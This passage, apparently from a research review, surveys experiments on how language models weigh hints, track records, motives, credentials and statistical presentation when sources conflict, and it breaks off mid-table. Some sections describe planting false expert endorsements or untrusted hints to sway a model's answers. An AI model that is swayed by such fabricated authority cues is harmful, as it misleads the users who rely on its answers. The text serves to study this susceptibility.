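As stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift increases by 5.89. The measured shift increased by 1.46 in Qwen3.5-2B and by 0.40 in Gemma 4-E2B. Gemma 4-E2B treated every predictor roughly as if it were right 60% to 73% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B gave almost exactly the right weight to the 95% predictor but far too much to all the weaker ones. A predictor that is never right rules out the answer it names, yet both models chose that answer more often once it was named. The share of runs in which they chose it rose from 49% to 79% for Qwen3.5-2B and from 49% to 73% for Gemma 4-E2B.

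With 200 runs, the estimated log-odds cannot exceed 6.0, so the true shifts for the most accurate predictors may be somewhat larger than the measured ones. That limit cannot explain why the models also shifted toward the answers of worthless predictors. Gemma 4-E2B's response varies so little with the stated accuracy that it must have made almost no use of the figure, whereas a reader who merely doubted the description might hedge.

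When told that a professor thinks a particular option is not the answer, both models moved away from it. Its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen3.5-2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4-E2B. The models seem to respond to whether a hint is worded for or against an answer, without inferring that an answer becomes less likely when an unreliable predictor names it.

Hints with no stated accuracy also had a large effect. The sentence "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" produced average shifts of 2.40 in Qwen3.5-2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4-E2B, which would be appropriate for sources that are right 79% and 73% of the time. A professor's hint produced shifts of 3.86 and 3.42. In one run, Qwen3.5-2B reasoned, "Maybe the dog knows basic physics." Giving weight to the dog's opinion could be reasonable because it might really be the user's, but that explanation doesn't apply to the independent predictor.

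When a source spreads its errors evenly, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the answer the source names and leaves the other answers' chances relative to one another unchanged. In Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, a change of this form accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference between the answers with and without a hint. The models therefore multiply the odds by a factor, as Bayes' rule requires, but they barely adjust the factor to the source. Guo and colleagues also produced this pattern in a small artificial task by rewarding a model for following hints.

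These three models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because hundreds of reasoning runs per question would have cost too much with larger ones. The results may not apply to the models that most people use. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested larger models with a coarser measure. It took exam questions, in English and four Indian languages, that a model had answered correctly, then added that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. Each model answered each version once, without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which the model switched to the source's option.

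| Model | Source is right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

A model should switch to a source's answer exactly when the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer, because the source's answer is then more probable. This holds for any number of options, provided that neither the model's remaining doubt nor the source's errors favour any particular wrong option. For example, a source that is right 90% of the time should overturn any answer that the model holds with less than 90% confidence, while a source that is right 20% of the time should overturn almost none.

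Gemma-4-31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to this pattern. Qwen3-32B switched answers on more than a quarter of the questions even for the 20% source, which would be correct only if it had less than 20% confidence in that many of its right answers. GPT-5.4 hardly distinguished between the sources. It answered only 46% of all the questions correctly without a hint, so if its confidence matched its accuracy, it should probably have deferred to the 90% source more often than one time in ten. But it may have had a reason not to, since the prompt gives no evidence that the source really chose the option attributed to it.

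Model size cannot explain these differences, because Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B are about the same size. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often a model switches to the same wrong option by chance, so the rates of 1% to 3% may not reflect any influence from the source.

### Recognising the better source and using it

Sources rarely come with a stated accuracy, so a reader usually has to estimate it from their past reports. A model can misread this record, or read it correctly but not use it. Zhang and colleagues test for each failure separately.

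In one of their 500 scenarios, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt lists eight earlier reports from each observer, along with trusted checks of whether each report was right. One observer was right seven times and the other four. The researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and, in a separate request, which location the evidence supports better. They then swap the two records and ask again. The table covers the eight models that recognised the better record almost every time, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

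| Model | Recognises the better record | Effect of swapping the records, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

GPT-6 Sol changed its answer after the swap in every scenario. Qwen3.8-27B never did, although it could nearly always identify which observer had the better record. Failure to identify the better observer cannot explain the small effects. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer in both versions, its swap effect stayed at 0.7 points.

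The recognition score overstates how accurately some models interpret the observers' records. When both observers had been right equally often, Qwen3.5-27B never recognised the tie, and Qwen3.8-27B recognised it at most 3% of the time. GPT-6 Sol recognised 99% of ties. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B correctly gave both observers' exact scores in only 36% of cases. A model can identify the better source without working out how much better it is, and the correct weight depends on the size of that difference.

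The Qwen models also ran with their reasoning mode off, while the commercial models used their providers' default settings. Some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may therefore come from reasoning rather than from a lasting difference between the models. Reasoning cannot fully explain the differences, because GPT-5.4 also ran on default settings and its swap effect was only 6.3 points. That small effect is consistent with its weak response to stated accuracy in the exam questions. In the same scenarios, however, GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70.2 points when reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one, so it does respond to some differences in evidence.

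### Is a complete reversal correct?

Whether GPT-6 Sol overreacts to the difference in track records depends on what it is asked to report. It may seem to overreact, because the difference between seven out of eight and four out of eight is modest and based on few cases.

Each record is a small sample of eight cases. If every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, the best estimates are 8/10, or 80%, for the better observer and 5/10, or 50%, for the other. With two possible locations, an observer who is right half the time provides no information, so only the better observer's report counts. If both locations were equally likely at first, the upper cabinet should have a probability of 80% when the better observer names it and 20% when the other observer does. Swapping the records should therefore move the probability by 60 percentage points, or by 75 if the reader takes the better observer's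 seven out of eight at face value.

The final question, however, asks only which location has better support. A reader whose probability for the upper cabinet moves from 80% to 20% should choose the upper cabinet the first time and the lower cabinet the second, in every scenario. This produces a 100-point effect without any overreaction. A model whose probability moves from 99% to 1% would make the same choices, as would one that always follows the better record, however small the difference.

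Zero can also be correct. Each scenario includes a trusted record of where the binder was two hours before the events the observers describe. Suppose the trusted record puts it in the lower cabinet, and the reader thinks there is a 90% chance that it stayed there. The probability that the binder is in the upper cabinet should then be 31% if the better observer names that cabinet and 3% if the other observer does. The track record has the same evidence weight as before, but the lower cabinet is the better choice in both cases.

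The observers' current reports also lack part of the binder's identifying tag. If there is an even chance that a report is about another binder, and so gives no information about this one, a report from the better observer is right only 65% of the time. The correct change in probability is then 30 points instead of 60.

The swap effects therefore show which models' choices depend on track records, but not whether the models give those records the right weight. Strong confidence in the earlier location might explain the zero effect in Qwen3.8-27B, but a second result makes this less likely. When Zhang and colleagues improved both observers' records together, from four correct reports to seven, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 94.3 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by only 0.2. An experimenter could test whether the weight is right by asking for probabilities and varying the record in small steps. A model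 that weighs records correctly would become gradually more confident as an observer's score rose from four to seven, while one that simply picks the better observer would show a sudden jump in confidence at five.

### Making the record count

The influence of a track record can change a lot without any new evidence. Zhang and colleagues added notes to all 500 scenarios and measured the swap effect again in three Qwen models. One version of the notes restated the relevant facts in a paragraph, including each source's record. Another arranged the same facts by source. A third added a general principle to the arranged facts, that the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and should not decide by the order of the text.

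| Version | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Facts arranged, with the principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts alone made the track record affect the two larger models' answers. Arranging the facts by source added little, and adding the principle raised the effect by a further 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B. Both models could therefore use the information they had, but did not do so by default, plausibly because they took "supported by the supplied evidence" to refer only to the current reports. The principle lists what should count, though it doesn't give the answer, so the increase may partly reflect the models following an instruction.

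Each model gave one answer per version of a scenario, so a final effect of about 65 points means that the swap reversed the model's choice in roughly two thirds of the scenarios. It does not mean that the model's probability moved by 65 points in each, so the effect's closeness to the correct change in probability is misleading.

The notes do not work on every model. Qwen3.5-9B never responded to track records, although the principle did make it more sensitive to whether reports came from separate observations. In another test on 300 scenarios, adding the exact scores raised the swap effect to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B but left it at zero in the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

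The evidence from real sources is also discouraging. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models changed their answers barely more for reliable news outlets than for unreliable ones. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with an outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at accepting true claims and resisting false ones, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

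An overall reliability rating has its own weakness, since an outlet may be accurate about elections and careless about medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tests how far models apply a source's record on one subject to another. The experimenters give fictional informants controlled records of accuracy, then compare how much those records affect belief in natural and in spiritual explanations of the same event. Neither explanation is known to be correct in the task, so a weaker effect for spiritual explanations would show where the model stops applying the record, but would not count as a factual error.

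### Motive

Reliability also depends on what a source stands to gain. A salesperson may know a product well and still be a poor guide to its quality, because they would recommend it whether or not it was good. A recommendation that is nearly as probable for a bad product as for a good one has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is weak evidence. People take motive into account. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of language models' vigilance, cites a 2011 finding that people consider scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

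Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compare language models with a rational model of this inference by the psychologist Kerem Oktar and colleagues. The rational model assumes that a speaker cares partly about the listener and partly about themselves:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker is more likely to say things that lead to a higher joint reward. The listener knows this and uses Bayes' rule to infer the product's probable quality from the recommendation.

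For example, suppose a good product is worth +1 to the buyer and a bad one −1, and the two are equally likely. Let the speaker recommend it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3R)), where R is the joint reward if the listener buys. A speaker with λ = 0.5 and no commission recommends a good product 82% of the time and a bad one 18% of the time, so a recommendation raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 82%. If the same speaker earns a commission worth 2, they recommend a good product 99% of the time and a bad one 82% of the time, so a recommendation raises the probability only to 55%. For a close friend with λ = 0.9, the commission lowers the probability only from 94% to 90%. A rational listener therefore discounts a recommendation most when the speaker has a large incentive and little concern for the listener.

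Wu and colleagues asked ten language models from 2024 and early 2025 to judge recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. Each setting had sixteen combinations of how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker earned for the recommendation. In separate conversations, the models also rated how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each payment would be. The researchers put these ratings into the rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the language models' judgments of the recommended options.

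Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the rational model and 0.92 to 0.94 with human judgments. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.29 to 0.61 with the rational model. Three reasoning models also did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and an average of 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it advised a user who had received it.

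A high correlation shows that a model ranks the speakers sensibly, but not that it discounts them enough. If a model consistently reduced its trust in a paid speaker by only a tenth of the correct amount, its correlation would still be perfect. The test also uses each model's own ratings of trust and incentive, so it measures coherence. Each model judged all sixteen speakers in one conversation, which draws attention to their differences, whereas an assistant reading a single sales pitch has no other speakers for comparison.

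In another experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a counting game in which a second player had solved an easier version of the same puzzle. Like people, the models moved their estimates less toward that player's advice than toward an answer they had secretly seen. They also moved further when the two players' interests were aligned. When the models reasoned in writing first, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions, whereas people moved 34% for advice and 37% for a secretly seen answer. Wu and colleagues regard this as excessive trust, but it may equally be good judgment, because the other player had the easier puzzle and the models' own first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time.

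The agreement with the rational model almost disappeared with real advertisements. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives improved the correlation by a statistically significant amount in eight of the twelve combinations, but the highest was still only 0.31. With this sentence, the fit was generally better for short transcripts than for long ones, which suggests that other details make the models less likely to take the motive into account.

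Some of the drop may have a less worrying cause, which is that motives probably varied much less in the YouTube segments than in the controlled experiment. Payments in the experiment ranged from nothing to $1,000 and speakers from strangers to loved ones, while every YouTube segment was a paid advertisement. A correlation is usually lower when there is less variation. Comparing sponsored and unsponsored reviews of the same products would better test whether the models discount for payment at all.

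A source that wants to deceive is the extreme case. If it knows the right answer, it will name a wrong one, and if it doesn't, its choice carries no information. Unless the reader suspects a double bluff, the named answer should become less likely or stay the same. When Guo and colleagues attributed a hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of the named answer moved in the wrong direction, rising by an average of 0.44 in both Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B. The description still had an effect, since the dog's hint added 2 or more.

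The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. In some runs they rejected the answer because of the stated motive, while in others they treated the sentence as an instruction to choose that answer. The effect also varied between questions, and the effect of a friend's hint partly predicted this variation. The malicious actor named a wrong answer to Qwen3.5-2B on 425 questions. From these, the researchers selected the 89 questions on which a friend's hint had the largest effect, after matching for the model's initial probability. The malicious hint raised the wrong answer's probability by 19.1 percentage points on these questions, compared with 5.9 on a random selection.

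Warning a model not to trust a hint reduced the hint's influence but did not eliminate it. Guo and colleagues placed the professor's and the dog's hints inside a passage that appeared to come from an external question-and-answer page, then added a sentence telling the model that the excerpt was untrusted and that it should not rely on the suggested answer. In Qwen3.5-2B, the warning reduced the shift caused by the professor's hint from 3.67 to 1.71 and the shift caused by the dog's from 2.01 to 0.99. In Gemma 4-E2B, the professor's shift fell from 3.60 to 2.06 and the dog's from 3.18 to 1.63. Even after the warning, the professor's hint carried as much weight as a source that is right 65% of the time in Qwen3.5-2B and 72% of the time in Gemma 4-E2B.

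## Authority and the appearance of rigour

Hovland and Weiss (1951) showed that the name on an article can change how much people believe it. American readers in their experiment found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a more credible source on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* (recounted in Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026, *Whose Facts Win?*). The two names carried several kinds of information, since Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and *Pravda* was the official paper of the Soviet Communist Party.

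"Authority" can refer to who a source is, what credentials it claims, or how expert its text looks. Each can be evidence of reliability, but under different conditions.

A source's identity is evidence when it indicates that the source has a record of being right about similar questions. A civil registry keeps birth records, so its report of a birth date deserves more weight than a stranger's, but it has no such advantage on questions about submarines. A credential is evidence if people who hold it are right more often about the subject and the source really holds it. The words "a professor thinks" in a prompt don't establish the second condition, because anyone can type them.

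The look of a text is evidence of its reliability as long as careful sources produce that look more often than careless ones. Suppose half of all reports are careful and right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and right 50% of the time. A reader who cannot tell them apart should treat each report as 70% reliable. If 80% of the careful reports describe their method and only 20% of the careless ones do, a report that describes its method is 82% reliable. If 80% of the careless reports come to describe their method too, the figure falls back to 70% and the description provides no information. A reader can still check some details for consistency, such as whether a reported margin of error fits the sample size.

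### Who the source is

Schuster and colleagues invented the facts and the sources, so that neither a model's prior knowledge nor the reputation of a real newspaper could affect the result. They started with descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The researchers attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user, and asked 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters which value was right.

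Source preference was measured by how much adding sources changed the probability of an answer. Suppose two tables give different dates. If a model gives the first date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when the first table is attributed to a civil registry and the second to a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Each pair of tables appeared in both orders to cancel any position bias.

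All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. This combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or relabelled the answers. When they added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave that option less than half the probability, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before.

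A sensible reader might well rank these sources the same way. Schuster and colleagues matched the invented agencies to the subject. For example, a civil registry, which ought to know a date of birth, reported on people. The models may therefore prefer the relevant record-keeper rather than governments in general. The researchers do not claim that one ranking suits every question, and they cite Oppenheimer and *Pravda* as a case in which an individual, rightly or wrongly, outranked a newspaper. Repeating the social media user's claim could also reverse the models' preference.

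All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just responding to a large number.

Asking a model which source it finds more credible is an unreliable way to predict which one it will side with when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences for 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models. In 38 of the 195 cases, the model significantly preferred one source when resolving a conflict and the other when asked directly. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, sided with younger people over older ones in the conflicts but rated older people as more credible. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger.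 The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their choices, so an audit based only on stated preferences would overstate how similarly the models behave.

A real source's reputation can affect how a model judges a text attributed to it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested two small OpenAI models and ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They showed each model two versions of a news story that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which version had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had stronger preferences than the smaller ones. When preferences were strong, the models mostly agreed on how to rank the outlets.

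The models' preferences among academic journals depended sensibly on the subject. They chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. But they were less consistent when the same information was presented in different ways. They often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age or the year it was founded. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the organisation's name, but in only 53% when given its social media handle.

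Khan and colleagues also gave the models three articles on each of 3,855 real news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices largely followed the names, and models selected right-leaning stories labelled as coming from left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to change this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

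Instructions worked much better when they told the model what to look for. In a separate task, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time by default and 70% when told to prioritise price. It may be easier to make a model use a cue than ignore one, which would fit the large effect of the guiding principle that Zhang and colleagues added to their scenarios.

These preferences are strong, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues found that reliable outlets changed models' answers barely more than unreliable ones. The tasks probably explain the difference. When a model must choose the better of two articles with the same content, only the outlet's name differs, so even a slight preference can settle every choice. To change a belief, the name has to carry enough weight against all the model's other evidence. A model's clear preference for an outlet can therefore have little effect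 on its answers to factual questions.

### What the source claims to be

Credentials have a large effect on some models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 (an open model with 671 billion parameters) and two small commercial models, Grok-3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They ended the prompt with a sentence saying that one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. The table shows how often the models agreed with nine advisers who were wrong.

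| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine other models. The percentages include answers that the models would have got wrong without advice. On reading comprehension, the models got about 11% of answers wrong on their own, so wrong answers from experts added about 25 percentage points and those from other models added about 5.

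Whether this is too much deference depends on how the experts reached their answers. On the reading questions, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds of the wrong answer by 7.97 in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 3.70 for nine other models and 2.31 for nine friends. With two possible answers, nine independent experts would justify a shift of 7.97 if each were right 71% of the time. If eight had copied the ninth, the ninth would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time to justify the same shift. The prompt gives no information about whether the experts answered independently. The shift may also be exaggerated, because it is calculated from uncalibrated token probabilities, which exaggerated log-odds in Gemma 3 12B.

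Bajaj and Tiganj made the advice right half the time, so on average it was uninformative. But a model that saw each question separately could not have detected this. It had only a report that several experts agreed, which would normally be good evidence. The experiment shows that the word "expert" increases the weight models give to advice, but it doesn't show that this weight is excessive.

In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models changed their original answers on only 4% to 13% of questions. When they did, they moved toward a human expert 91% of the time on reading comprehension, 95% on multi-step reasoning and 81% on moral judgment. When the person was a friend, those figures were 40%, 38% and 28%, so the tested models more often sided with the other language model. That may be reasonable, since these models answered about nine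 in ten of the reading and reasoning questions correctly without help.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied expertise in finer steps. They took exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine and added a line in which a person endorsed one of the options, with four ranks of endorser for each subject. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The clearest results came from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on one set of medical questions, where its accuracy without an endorsement was 54.3%. The table gives the change in its accuracy in percentage points.

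| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Mammen and colleagues call it a safety vulnerability that the model's accuracy drops when a physician endorses a wrong answer. It is one if an attacker can write the endorsement, but the same deference helps when the endorsement comes from a real physician. The model's accuracy was 92.4% when the physician endorsed the right answer and 18.7% when they endorsed a wrong one. Deferring this much improves overall accuracy if the physician is right more than about 48% of the time, and a real board-certified physician almost certainly would be on medical exam questions.

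Some of the other figures are hard to interpret as effects of trust. A first-year student's endorsement of the right answer lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B by 12.7 points. On the mathematics questions, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B rose by 11.4 points when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. Endorsing a wrong answer gives the model no information that could raise its accuracy, so the added line must have affected the answers for some other reason. The researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write anything first, and tested this way, Qwen-2.5-14B got only 29.5% of the mathematics questions right to begin with. Their conclusion that reasoning models are just as susceptible has the same limitation, since those models had no chance to reason.

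The relevance of a credential probably also matters. Schuster and colleagues found that adding "Dr.", "Prof." or "PhD" to a person's name had only a weak effect on which table a model relied on. A doctorate is no reason to think that someone knows another person's date of birth, whereas a physician's qualification bears directly on a medical question.

Mammen and colleagues also found a link between credentials and writing style. They collected correct answers to the same questions in the typical styles of a professor and a high-school student, with no mention of who had written them. They fed both sets to a model and averaged the difference in its internal activity to get a pattern that represents expert style. When they subtracted this pattern while the model read a physician's wrong endorsement, the model's accuracy recovered toward its level without an endorsement. Adding the pattern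 made the model more likely to follow endorsers of low rank.

A job title and a professional tone therefore seem to influence these models partly through the same internal pattern, although the pattern came from text without any titles. However, the comparison covers only endorsements of wrong answers. Subtracting the pattern might make a model less responsive to every endorsement, including the physician's endorsements of right answers, which help it.

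### How expert the text looks

Early work suggested that style had little influence on models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models including LLaMA-2 Chat and GPT-4 pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Adding scientific references to a passage did not make a model more likely to adopt its answer, and sometimes made this less likely. Adding an opening line stating that the passage was about the question made the model considerably more likely to adopt its answer. The passages came without web addresses or publication dates, so the study did not examine the influence of who had published them.

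Later experiments have added named sources and tested newer models. Some find much larger effects of presentation, though the effects vary. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) compared citations from a claim's own field with citations from other fields. The citation's field changed Claude Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate by less than one percentage point. On legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated 7% of the time with a legal citation and 36% of the time with a citation from another field. One would expect the opposite from a model that weighted citations by relevance.

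Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, separate the appearance of rigour from its substance. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. All six predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, so the results may not apply to the latest commercial models.

Each model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and then gives its own estimate. In one scenario, the number is the percentage of customers that a company retains. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers might give figures of 45%, 48% and 45%, while an analyst gives 75%. Only the wording of the analyst's message changes:

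- The plain version gives the figure and mentions a model of customer losses.
- A second version adds a plausible method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts.
- A third adds a valid 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% to that method.
- A fourth has the same method but an impossible interval of 74.97% to 75.03%.
- Two further versions replace the method with technical jargon that does not suit the task, one with statistics and one without.

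With 2,400 accounts, the margin of error should be about 1.7 percentage points. A margin of 0.03 points would require about eight million accounts.

The researchers measure the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index, an adaptation of the weight of advice. It replaces the judge's initial estimate with the average of the other sources:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

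In the example, the other sources average 46%. If the model answers 60.5%, it has moved 14.5 of the 29 points toward the analyst, and the index is 0.5. A simple average of all four sources would give an index of 0.25.

When no other source supported the analyst, adding the plausible method and valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.45 compared with the plain message. The increase ranged from 0.24 in Qwen3-32B to 0.67 in OLMo 3.1. The unsuitable jargon had very little effect on the index, so not everything that sounds technical raises it. Mentioning the partner's seniority also had almost no effect, and disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only about 0.02.

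Adding impossible statistics to the plausible method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. For example, if the index were 0.40 with the method alone and 0.50 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.47 with impossible ones. Because an impossible statistic is no better than no statistic, the index with impossible statistics should be no higher than 0.40.

### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

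To test whether the models could recognise the flaws, Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message by itself and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only the reviews that identified the specific flaw. The models often identified it, but how often depended heavily on the scenario.

The next table compares these results with the analyst's share of the total influence that the four sources had on the estimate, averaged over the six models. If the sources had equal influence, each share would be 25%. In the advertising scenario, the impossible statistic is a p-value lower than the experiment could produce. In the disease scenario, it is a correlation of 0.97 between measurements that are too noisy to agree so closely.

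| Scenario | Reviews that identified the flaw | Share with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising returns | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 75–97%, but 20% for GPT-5.4 | 65% | 74% | 79% |

The overall figure of 74% does not show these differences. In the retention scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see, the impossible interval increased the analyst's influence by less than a third as much as a valid one did. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, it added at most one percentage point to the analyst's share, which is close to the correct response. In the advertising scenario, the models rarely found the flaw even when they were looking for it, so their failure to discount the interval in the chat shows a lack of knowledge.

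The disease scenario provides the best evidence that models can recognise a flaw and still not use that knowledge. When asked for a review, five of the six models usually identified the impossible correlation, yet in the chat the analyst had more influence with that correlation than with the valid one. Unlike the request for an estimate, the request for a review directed the models' attention to possible errors, so the change of task may matter as much as the presence of other sources.

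Models sometimes noticed a flaw in the chat and relied on the analyst anyway. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of runs. They still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those runs, depending on the model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" and then gave "significant weight" to the analysis. It settled on 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's figure of 49% and far from the others' average of about 82%.

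Pradhan and Goley accept that it is reasonable to give a source credit for its method, and the method accounts for more than half of the analyst's gain in each scenario. The analyst's message describes a sound method, and the 2,400 accounts are still evidence even though the interval was badly calculated. But this does not explain why adding an impossible statistic to the same method should increase the analyst's influence. If anything, the statistic should reduce it, because someone who reports an interval more than fifty times too narrow may have made other serious mistakes or invented the analysis.

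The researchers also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. This rules out the possibility that precise numbers merely pull the models' estimates toward them. In the retention scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 94% of the time with the method alone, 98% with valid statistics and 52% with impossible ones. In the disease scenario, the figures were 97%, 98% and 100%. Opus 4.5 therefore trusted the source much less when the flaw was obvious, but not when it was subtler, although it identified the subtler flaw in 96% of its reviews.

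### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley used probes to look for the cause inside the two open models. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict a property of the text the model is processing. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by learning one subject's vocabulary. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random example with the property above a random example without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

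A probe that distinguished suitable from unsuitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen3-32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1. A probe that distinguished valid from impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56 while the models were reading the chat. When they read the analyst's message alone, the corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.88. (For some pairs of scenarios the signal pointed the opposite way, and the researchers counted a consistent reversal as a success.)

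These models have a general internal signal for whether a method sounds right for the task. They also have signals for whether the numbers are possible, but the probes can no longer detect them once the message is one of four in a conversation. This fits the behaviour in the disease scenario. But a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one because, as the researchers acknowledge, the information could be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

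### Asking models to check

Pradhan and Goley tried three more instructions, again in chats where no other source supported the analyst. A general reminder to evaluate all sources critically did not help. An instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the index by 0.04 to 0.24 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.03 to 0.17 for valid ones.

The third instruction was a checklist naming the flaws. It told the model to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the study, and to give less weight to any source that failed a check. The researchers meant this to test the most that prompting could achieve, since a real user would not know the flaw in advance. The table shows the index before and after adding the checklist.

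| Model | Impossible statistics, before | Impossible, with checklist | Valid statistics, before | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
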